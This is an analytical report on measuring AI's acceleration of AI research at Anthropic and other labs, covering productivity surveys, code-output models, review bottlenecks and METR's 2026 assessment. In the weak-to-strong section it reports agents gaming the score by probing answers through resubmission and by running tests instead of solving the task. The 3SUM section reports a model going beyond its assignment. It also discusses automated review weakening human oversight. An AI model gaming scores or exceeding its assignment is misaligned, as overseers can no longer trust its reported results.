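A researcher at METR (2026) had a language model read 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven colleagues and estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold, but the researcher believes productivity rose by much less.

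A METR survey of 349 technical workers, published in May 2026, helps explain why. METR asked separately about speed (how long the same tasks would take without AI) and value (how much more useful the person's work was with AI). The median answer was 3 times for speed and between 1.4 and 2 times for value, depending on the wording of the question.

An example from METR shows how much an apparent speedup from AI can differ from the increase in the value of the work. Suppose a researcher spends 10% of a week building a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI, and AI doesn't speed up the rest of the week. Repeating the whole week without AI would take 0.9 + 3 = 3.9 weeks, so the researcher seems to be working almost four times as fast. But if the website hardly matters, the week's work is worth little more than a week's work without AI.

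METR suspects that Anthropic's respondents may also be thinking of tasks they took on because of AI. If speed overstates value by the same proportion at Anthropic as in the survey, working four times as fast corresponds to producing 1.9 to 2.7 times the value. This conversion is rough because METR's sample was not representative and only about 2% of the people it emailed responded. The survey's answers about value may themselves be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more measures of value. It could check public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

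### What eightfold code implies about uplift

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR reached a similar range without relying on self-reports. He started from Anthropic's eightfold growth in code and asked how much faster researchers would have to do all their work to get the same gain without AI.

His argument makes three main assumptions. A line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, AI helps only with code, and researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. Kwa also assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, roughly the median of what people told him they found reasonable. He then applies a standard economic formula:

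research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and code output grows eightfold while other work stays the same, research output grows by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.83. More generally, it grows by a factor of M^β, where M is the growth factor for code and β is the share of time researchers used to spend coding. With eightfold growth in code, research output more than doubles only if that share was more than a third.

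The formula also sets σ, here the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, at 1. Kwa tries other values and finds that they make little difference:

| σ | Coding speed-up per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

When σ is low, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so researchers spend less of their time coding. They can then produce eight times as much code only if AI makes coding far faster, which frees a lot of time for everything else. When σ is high, researchers spend most of the day coding, so a much smaller speed-up per hour is enough. The uplift is close to 2.8 either way. In a version where AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. Kwa's central estimate is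 about 2.5.

The weakest assumption is that a line of code is still worth as much as before. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, a middle value that Kwa calls sketchy, the eightfold growth shrinks to 4.4-fold and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. He doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. Anthropic's output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level at the end of 2025, when AI was already writing most of the code, to 8 times by mid-2026.

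Some of the new code may also do little for research. People at METR have built a tool to visualise the links between a project's tasks, and have redone a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Researchers may spend more time coding than their research requires because coding with AI is fun.

Nate Rush, a co-author of the METR trial, agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa puts too much weight on a single metric. If AI makes code 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, useful code has grown only about 2.5-fold. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6.

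Rush's caution seems justified, because the narrow range in the table depends on researchers writing only code that is worth their time. Kwa argues that σ cannot be very low, since researchers would then have little reason to write so much code. A sceptic could use the same numbers to argue that σ is low and researchers are writing too much code. On the other hand, Kwa assumes that AI helps only with code. If it also makes the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, his estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22.

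An uplift of 2.83 would still be far from doubling the pace of AI progress. By Greenblatt's method, with compute unchanged, it would make research 1.77 times as fast and model improvement about 1.5 times as fast. This is consistent with Anthropic's April 2026 statement, quoted by Kwa, that AI's contribution was "well short" of a sustained doubling.

### How much of the extra code reaches users

Studies outside the frontier companies compare code with later stages of production. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

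He and colleagues also compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, using developers whose AI use had not changed to account for company-wide trends. Their cautious estimate is a 1.46-fold gain. Developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. He and colleagues think other companies should expect smaller gains, because this one paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new projects, where the gains were largest.

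By the end of the study, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. That share is at least as high as Claude's share of the code at Anthropic, although the companies measure it differently. But the company's lines of code per developer had only slightly more than doubled, while Anthropic's had grown eightfold. The share of work a company attributes to AI is therefore a poor guide to how much its output has grown.

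Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, commits (saved bundles of code changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%.

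The results for agents that work alongside a developer are the closest comparison with Anthropic. Lines of code rose by 741%, or about 8.4-fold, nearly the same as Anthropic's growth. But commits only about doubled, pull requests rose by 65%, and releases rose by 20%. Coding agents tend to write longer code, which may inflate line counts but should have little effect on releases. Similarly, the number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

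Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to the human work that each later stage still needs. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next. If σ, the elasticity in Kwa's model, were that low, AI would have to make coding about 270 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. But the two elasticities describe different kinds of work, and the estimate of 0.25 comes only from autocomplete tools. More recent agents do better than the model predicts because they also help with the later stages.

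The 20% rise in releases may understate how much Anthropic's research improved, because a count of releases ignores how much each one contains, and AI researchers may write a lot of code to run one experiment. But the study shows that eightfold growth in code can come with very little growth in finished products. A Harvard study of more than 700 software companies, described in UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, found a milder version of this pattern. After the companies adopted AI agents, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%, with no significant change in how many planned tasks and features they completed.

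### How human review became a bottleneck

Human review at Anthropic became a bottleneck because AI made code much faster to write without making people much faster at reading it. Suppose an engineer used to spend an hour a day reviewing colleagues' code. If everyone produces eight times as much code and the engineer reviews it as carefully as before, review takes eight hours, the whole workday. A company can let code wait, have people read less carefully, or give some of the reviewing to AI.

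The company that He and colleagues studied relied mainly on AI to handle the increase in code review. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. AI reviewers covered about 84%, up from about 19%. The share of pull requests that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But people may not have noticed some faults, and the measure misses code that works now but will be hard to maintain.

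The companies in the Harvard study left more of the work to people, and AI agents wrote only 23% of review comments. The time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%.

AI developers' public projects show a similar decline in attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that across projects from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers, human reviewers left fewer comments per thousand lines over time, on both AI-written and other code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) finds that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub get no review, and that AI agents dominate the reviews that do happen. People who take part often steer an agent instead of judging the code themselves. Review may be different for a frontier company's private code, where a mistake could ruin an expensive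 training run.

At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before anyone can merge them. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. Those bugs had got past excellent engineers, so catching even a third of them is useful. Favaro and Clark do not report how much of the merged code a person still reads.

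Automating review can speed up research, but it also gives AI part of the role of setting direction, because reviewers decide which results the company can trust. If people approve changes they do not understand, they keep formal authority over the code while AI makes more of the actual judgments.

### Which scenarios these figures rule out

The figures show that AI was of more than a little use in AI research by mid-2026, but the stall scenario remains possible because output could keep growing for some time after models stopped improving. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers produced about 12% more when they first adopted AI, and the gain kept growing as they used it more. He and colleagues could not tell whether practice or better models explained the growth, because when they tested a made-up model release dated August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the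 real ones.

Demirer and colleagues have some evidence that better models increase output. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain in output held roughly steady for months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. But if practice with the tools also increases output, rising output at an AI company is weak evidence that its models are still improving.

Counts of output also can't be used to distinguish human-directed work from full automation. Suppose a researcher chooses an experiment, Claude writes 5,000 lines of code for it, and a colleague studies the code before approving it. Now suppose Claude chooses the same experiment and writes the same code, and a person approves it without reading it. Claude's share of the code and the number of lines per engineer are the same in both cases, although people direct the research only in the first. Output per engineer can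 rise because each person directs more work or because people have stopped directing much of it.

Success rates have a similar problem. In May 2026, Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks at Anthropic, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude judged the sessions, counting one as successful if Claude clearly completed the task without needing correction. The rise may well reflect better work, but a session can also go uncorrected because nobody checked it closely.

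Favaro and Clark report that staff at Anthropic still chose the goals, and this is their evidence that the company had not reached full automation.

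## Experiments on whether AI can choose what to research

Researchers can test whether a model can choose what to research by letting it make some of the choices and judging them. This is more direct than counting code, which doesn't show whether a person or a model chose the experiment behind it. In some experiments people have set both the task and the measure of success, in others they have set only the problem and how it is scored, and in a few they have let the model decide what is worth testing. So far, models have produced their most impressive results in experiments where people left them the fewest choices.

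### Speeding up a fixed piece of code

Anthropic runs the same test on each model it releases. The model gets code that trains a small language model, and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code 2.9 times as fast on average. Clark's *Automating AI Research* lists later scores of 16.5 times for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, 30 times for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and 52 times for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

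A 52-fold speed-up on this test does not make Anthropic's real model training 52 times as fast. The speed-up depends on how much waste the starting code contains, and a company's own training software should contain much less because its engineers tune it constantly. The test code also runs on an ordinary processor, so the test leaves out the difficulties of coordinating thousands of AI chips. The scores are useful for comparing models because every model starts from the same code. They are less useful for comparing models with people, since a person reaches a 4-fold speed-up in a working day but might reach a much larger one in a month.

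Every attempt in this test gets an objective score. The test doesn't require the model to evaluate whether speed is the right goal or whether the time would be better spent on something else.

### Solving an open problem with a fixed score

Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave Claude much more freedom in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026. Their experiment concerns weak-to-strong supervision, a problem in AI safety. People may one day have to train AI systems that are more capable than they are, using their own flawed judgments as training data. Wen and colleagues imitated this with two small open models. The weaker model labelled the training data, making many mistakes, and the stronger one had to learn from those labels without picking up the mistakes. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer.

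They measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

gap recovered = (method − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A method that gets the strong model to 65% recovers a quarter of the gap, so it scores 0.25.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each agent proposed ideas, ran experiments and analysed the results in its own workspace, and shared findings and code through a forum. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

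The agents had about seven times as many hours as the two human researchers, who put in about 112 hours by working eight-hour days for a week. The researchers were also adapting old methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Even so, if an hour of agent research costs $22, a company may not care much about the extra hours.

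People chose the problem and the score, and gave each of the nine agents a different, loosely worded direction to start from. When Wen and colleagues left these directions out, the agents soon crowded into a few approaches, such as training a model on its own answers, and finished with a lower score. Asking Claude to write a long list of specific ideas in advance did not help, because the ideas clustered in the same way and many that sounded principled failed in practice. But the researchers also misjudged many directions, as the agents succeeded in many that the researchers had expected to fail.

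The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. They learned correct answers by changing a single answer, resubmitting and checking whether the score rose. On a second dataset, where the task was to judge whether computer programs were correct, agents wrote tests and ran the programs instead of learning from the weak teacher. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, so people still had to decide which results to believe.

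The agents' methods carried over unevenly to new settings. The best one scored 0.94 on mathematics data and 0.47 on coding data, about double the human baseline on coding, according to Clark's newsletter Import AI (*Automating alignment research; safety study of a Chinese model; HiFloat4*, 2026). Another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. Wen and colleagues then tested a method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method had scored 0.78 in the small experiment, but here it improved results by only half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect this was because they tried only the simplest way of asking the larger model for its preferences. However, they also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit quirks of the particular models and data.

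A company that wants to use agents like these therefore has to supply problems whose scores are hard to cheat and whose solutions work at full scale. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck in this kind of research to move from coming up with ideas and testing them to designing such scores. People would then still play a large part in setting the direction of research, since whoever designs the score decides what counts as progress.

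### Choosing the next step

Most research has no score that updates after every attempt. Anthropic tested a narrower kind of judgment, choosing the next step, using real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended questions such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction before getting back on track. Various Claude models received the work up to each moment and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher had done.

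Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

Anthropic selected these moments because the human choice was poor, so the percentages may not hold for typical moments. It ran the same test on 127 other moments where the researcher's next move had been strong, and there the models' proposals won only about 20% of the time. The low figure is some evidence that the judge didn't simply prefer Claude's suggestions, because such a judge would have preferred them here too. It also shows how much the result depends on the selection. If all research moments were like one set or the other, a model that won 64% of the first and 20% of the second would win more than half overall only if the human choice was poor in over two thirds of them.

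A model's suggestion can fail to beat a researcher's strong choice and still be good advice, because an equally good suggestion does not count as a win. A model can also be useful without beating researchers on average if it can warn them when they are about to waste an afternoon. But researchers would have to decide when to follow its advice without knowing the outcome, which the judge in this test knew.

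The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence than either number alone, because both models were tested on the same moments. With only 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. The test covers only the next step in an investigation that a person had already decided to begin.

### Deciding which experiments are worth running

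In *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), the models had to find the research question themselves. Kanke gave six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, seven language-processing papers only weeks old. For each paper, a model proposed five cheap experiments, predicted whether each would pass a threshold it had set, and ranked them by how worthwhile they were to run. Other AI agents then attempted every experiment, regardless of rank, and three AI auditors judged the results.

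The auditors and a separate check for earlier work found 194 of the 415 proposed experiments to be sound, valuable and new, a good yield for experiments limited to 45 minutes on one chip. But the models seldom proposed work far removed from the paper they were given. About two thirds of the experiments built on the paper, a quarter checked one of its claims, and only 5% opened a new direction. For one paper, the four larger models all proposed the same check first, both alone and in teams. Only 73 of the 194 good experiments went beyond the paper in a way that AI reviewers considered non-obvious.

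The models were worse at choosing among experiments than at proposing them. Their top-ranked experiment was the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was a better choice than the first experiment the model had written down. Reading the code and searching the literature did not measurably improve the models' predictions of the experiments' outcomes. A fresh copy of the same model, given only the paper and the five proposals, predicted them about as well.

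A company with limited compute needs this ability to choose, so the result is discouraging for full automation. It is also incomplete, because Kanke did not ask human researchers to rank the same experiments, and they might not have done better. AI models also made all the judgments of value, and they may share the blind spots of the models they were judging.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) do compare models with human researchers. They gave models the research literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas, including code generation and automated research, and collected more than 90,000 research proposals. They then measured how closely these proposals resembled the papers that people published in each area in 2026. The human baseline was how closely those papers resembled one another. The models reached about 26% of this baseline in the literature they cited and 18% in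 their ideas. They often identified the problems that people were working on but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches.

Resemblance to human papers is an odd measure of judgment, because an excellent idea that nobody else had would score zero. To check whether the measure missed such ideas, Zhong and colleagues asked experts to compare proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The experts gave the lowest ratings to proposals that matched no human paper, so most of these were weak ideas. The human researchers had another advantage, however, since someone publishing in August 2026 had seen months of new results that the models had not.

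The scores also do not rise with newer models. In the field of machine learning systems, with no topic assigned, Llama 4 Scout from April 2025 covered 4.3% of the content of the human papers' ideas, as weighted by the benchmark. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from July 2026 covered 1.4%, and other human papers covered 13.6%. Either research judgment has not improved along with other abilities, or resemblance to human papers does not measure it. It is hard to tell which, because the models tested included several small, cheap ones.

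### Who chose the problem in the 3SUM result

The most striking case of a model leaving its assigned path comes from theoretical computer science. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes time proportional to n² for a list of n numbers, so a list ten times as long takes a hundred times as long to check. For decades nobody could lower the exponent, and many other results came to depend on the hypothesis that it could not be lowered. In October 2026, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted this hypothesis with an algorithm whose exponent is 1.9992. Even with no overheads, the new method would save less than 2% of the time on a list of a billion numbers. The same approach refuted a similar hypothesis about finding shortest paths through a network.

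An internal Anthropic model discovered the algorithm. According to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, an Anthropic employee was using it to investigate open problems in the theory of cryptography. One of these concerned encryption schemes that are secure only if a certain network problem is hard to solve for typical inputs. The employee asked the model to verify and improve the schemes. It instead found a fast algorithm for typical inputs, and then one that works for every input. The model produced 16 million tokens (word fragments) without human input along the way.

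A person chose the field and the starting problem, and the model chose to attack the assumption underneath it. This was arguably within the assignment, since anyone verifying a security scheme should check whether its assumption holds. But an algorithm for typical inputs was enough to undermine the schemes. The model went further and extended the algorithm to all inputs, which answered a much more important question that nobody had asked.

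The model also chose a good method. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches built on other algebraic identities, without success. The model started from an older identity that turned out to have the right structure.

Estimating a success rate would require knowing not just about this one success but also how often models abandon their assignments and find nothing. People also did a good deal of work after the discovery. Anthropic brought the algorithm to the two computer scientists, who simplified and strengthened it and worked out its further consequences. A proof can be checked without running an experiment, so a model working in mathematics can pursue many bad ideas at little expense, but testing a new training method at full scale means paying for the run.

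In another case, from August 2026, a person's contribution was smaller but still mattered. Anthropic describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, told a research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The model tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and after another day and a half, using about 60 subagents, it found a new lower bound but not a proof. Choosing the problem and deciding to continue are both parts of setting a research direction, and neither required Sumner to do any mathematics.

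### OpenAI's research intern and researcher

OpenAI has set target dates for AI that carries out research and, to some extent, directs it. In October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman said the company aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. In July 2026, senior OpenAI researcher Noam Brown told The Information that he would already choose the company's GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

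On 6 September, OpenAI declared in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had met the first goal, an AI research intern. The paper defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition does not require the system to choose what to research, and it allows for a lot of human help. Over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

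The 2028 goal is more relevant to full automation. Fortune (2026) describes the planned researcher as a system that could set its own research questions. OpenAI reports "strong progress" towards this goal, but most of its published figures concern execution. By mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in the research organisation, while high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text they produced. That share would probably be small even if agents made important decisions, because choosing between two training runs can take one sentence, while the code for either takes thousands of lines.

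OpenAI says that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Kanke cites a METR risk assessment that found no evidence that agents set research agendas or made budget decisions at four frontier companies. OpenAI also intends the automated researcher to work under human supervision, so the company could meet its 2028 goal and remain in the human-directed scenario, as long as the supervisors still choose among the questions the system proposes.

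### Whether training can produce research judgment

Researchers expected this division of labour before agents could do either part. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers. All eight expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on coding and debugging rather than on forming hypotheses or analysing results. A year later, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers. Fifteen distinguished between having good ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate.

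One PhD student told Field and colleagues that current training might never be enough, because most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, but models tend to learn what is typical in their data. Experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the exceptional ideas in advance, the student said, so there is no reliable source of correct answers to train on. A professor in the same study saw no obstacle. He described much of AI research as a huge search through the decisions that affect a model's performance, which a machine can do with enough compute.

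Clark takes a position between them. He wrote in May 2026 that AI could not yet invent radical new ideas but might not need to. He and Favaro repeated this cautious argument in their essay a month later. As weak evidence against machine creativity, he noted that people still cited a famous 2016 move by the Go program AlphaGo, and that no more recent flash of insight had replaced it. The 3SUM algorithm, which came five months after he wrote, is a good candidate for such an insight.

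Two attempts to train judgment directly suggest it is at least partly learnable. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes small models trained to predict which of two research ideas would perform better in experiments. After this training, they outperformed frontier models many times their size. This supports the optimists, since practice with known outcomes improved the skill. But it also means the frontier models had not acquired the skill to the same degree from their general training, so a company can't assume the next, larger model will have it.

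*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations as the signal instead. A model learned to predict which paper other researchers would cite more, and its accuracy improved with more data and greater model size. It also worked on later papers and on fields it had not trained on. The gains held up when the papers being compared had similar authors, institutions and topics, so the model had learned more than to recognise prestigious laboratories. However, popular subjects still attract more citations, and a second model trained to score well with the first produced ideas that were only judged more promising. Such ratings can mislead. Kanke cites a study in which models' ideas had an advantage over those of human experts, but the advantage disappeared when researchers carried the ideas out.

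Wen and colleagues suggest that if only results matter, trying a wide variety of ideas might work as well as having good research taste. Whether it does depends on the cost of each test. Suppose one idea in fifty works. At $100 a test, a company can try all fifty for $5,000 and has little need for taste. At $10 million a test, trying all fifty would cost $500 million, and a researcher who could narrow them down to five would save the company $450 million. Variety can therefore replace taste in small experiments, but only if their results hold at the scale of a frontier model. The failed transfer to Claude Sonnet 4 is a reason to doubt that they do.

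In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that some problems are so hard that a computer must try nearly every possible answer. The two scientists who proposed the hypothesis disagree about what AI will leave for people to do. Ramamohan Paturi said in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that people can still shape the frontier of research. Russell Impagliazzo was less confident. He expected AI to do most of the solving and people to do the verifying and explaining, perhaps only until the following year.

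Which side is right about AI research may depend on how much feedback is available. Agents record every failed attempt, while human researchers rarely publish theirs, and Wen and colleagues see these logs as training data for future agents. A company can gather thousands of such lessons from experiments that last a few hours. It gets far fewer from decisions such as whether to spend a year on a new architecture, and it seldom learns what a different choice would have led to.

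## METR's 2026 assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic

Tests of research judgment and counts of code don't show how fast a company's models are improving. Outsiders usually have to infer this from released models, which may be months behind the company's best. Anthropic gave METR access to its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup.

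### What METR could examine

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes METR's summary of what Anthropic provided. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how much more efficient the company's training methods had become, and figures on training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. It also saw which employees Anthropic credited with particular improvements and what the company forecast for a future model. METR interviewed key staff about 15 times. METR and Anthropic set the topics beforehand and left out the most sensitive ones.

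Two Anthropic employees met METR's team often, collected data for it and commented on its analysis. METR believes these two know more than anyone else at Anthropic about measuring how much AI speeds up the company's research. Outsiders could hardly have understood the data without their help, but this meant METR relied on Anthropic's staff to interpret the company's own numbers. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

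The unreleased models matter a great deal to the result. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic gave METR the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 for the newest three, which finished training between July and October. The podcast host Luisa Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that all three are better than any model the public has seen.

### From benchmark scores to an acceleration figure

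METR's main statistic comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, and models released years apart have rarely taken the same ones, so nobody can compare their raw scores directly. Epoch's method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

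C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a reflects how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Fitting C, D and a to all the known scores at once makes it possible to compare two models' capabilities even if they share few benchmarks.

The next step is to plot the C of each new best model against its date and fit a straight line. The slope of the line is the rate of progress in points per year. The acceleration is the slope in the recent period divided by the slope in the earlier one.

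Anthropic gives an example in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the technical document released with the model. The company fitted a line to the scores of eight of its models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6, and found a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line. Gaining 5.8 points at the old rate would have taken 0.43 years, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend.

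The rate implied by a five-month lead depends on how long Anthropic took to gain it. The table assumes that the company started exactly on the old line.

| Time taken to gain the 5.8-point lead | Points gained at the old rate | Points actually gained | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2.3 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| 6 months | 6.8 | 12.6 | 1.9 |
| 12 months | 13.6 | 19.4 | 1.4 |

The same jump looks much smaller when measured over a year instead of two months. If later models maintained the lead without extending it, the figure would keep falling towards 1. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, was only 1 point above the old line, but it was a weaker model and so did not count towards the company's frontier.

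thezvi notes that the newer internal models make it hard to argue that Mythos Preview was a single step up with no change in the underlying rate, an argument the released models alone would allow. If progress ran at 1.9 times the 13.6-point baseline for a full year, Anthropic would be about 12 points above the old line, more than twice Mythos Preview's lead. Internal models must be dated carefully, since a model can finish training months before its release. Dating the older models by release and the newest by training would make the recent slope look too steep.

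### The estimate and its range

METR estimates that the index scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR writes that Anthropic appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it (quoted in Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models, according to Infobae.

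The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of doing the calculation. When METR varied its analysis choices, the estimates ranged from 1.1, which is hardly an acceleration, to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4.

The lower figure across the industry has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic may have been behind its competitors during the earlier period, in which case part of its acceleration came from catching up and would end once it reached the front. Or the other companies may have sped up as much as Anthropic did, but their best models were still unreleased and so missing from the data. The index alone can't show which explanation is right.

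METR's overall judgment also draws on the other internal evidence. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the opening pages, gives the judgment in full. Most of the METR staff on the project came to think that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, and they still disagree among themselves.

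METR considers any clear acceleration surprising in itself. Returns diminish and past progress depended partly on larger training runs, so a company can only speed up with a remarkable increase in some other input. Research labour from AI is an obvious candidate, but faster progress doesn't show that AI caused it.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. If Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its earlier pace, AI would account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its earlier pace.

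Part of the case for this rests on ruling out other causes. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster. A burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough may have set off the acceleration, but Rodriguez says these cannot explain why it has lasted so long. But METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and Anthropic also attributed the jump in Mythos Preview to human efforts. The 80% figure therefore applies to October 2026 and is little guide to the year as a whole.

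The argument from duration is open to doubt because a technical change has sustained a similar acceleration before. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, when AI still did little of the work at AI companies, and kept that pace for about two years. Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and with more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. In a separate analysis, it found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models, though it could not determine a precise rate. If Anthropic had found a method of comparable importance in late 2025, its models might have kept improving at double speed for a year without AI doing much of the research.

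METR's confident statement about compute also covers only the growth of training compute. In the article on Anthropic's compute, Tadepalli attributes much of the acceleration to compute for research and development, which includes experiments. More experiments would speed up progress even if people designed every one of them. A check on how Anthropic divided its compute might have helped separate this explanation from the effect of AI labour, but METR dropped it. The two are hard to separate in any case, because AI agents use some of the same chips and decide how to use the others.

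Several smaller causes could also have combined to produce the acceleration, such as slightly better data, slightly more staff and more compute for experiments in the same year. Eliminating rival explanations works less well against such a combination than against a single cause that would have to account for all of the acceleration. METR may have had evidence against this possibility, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure.

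### Staff estimates of their own productivity

In the October polls, Anthropic's employees had reported a much larger effect, a twelvefold increase in productivity. According to The Indian Express, this was double the figure staff gave for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

METR gives these answers very little weight, because employees put little effort into them and individual uplift is not the same as speeding up the whole company. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier company survey for its small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and cited its own research showing that people judge such effects poorly.

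Greenblatt's formula also gives the uplift needed to produce the measured acceleration. With unchanged compute, an acceleration of 1.9 requires an uplift of about 4.7, or 3.8 if AI supplied only 80% of the extra pace. On these assumptions, AI would still account for METR's result even if staff were overstating their productivity threefold.

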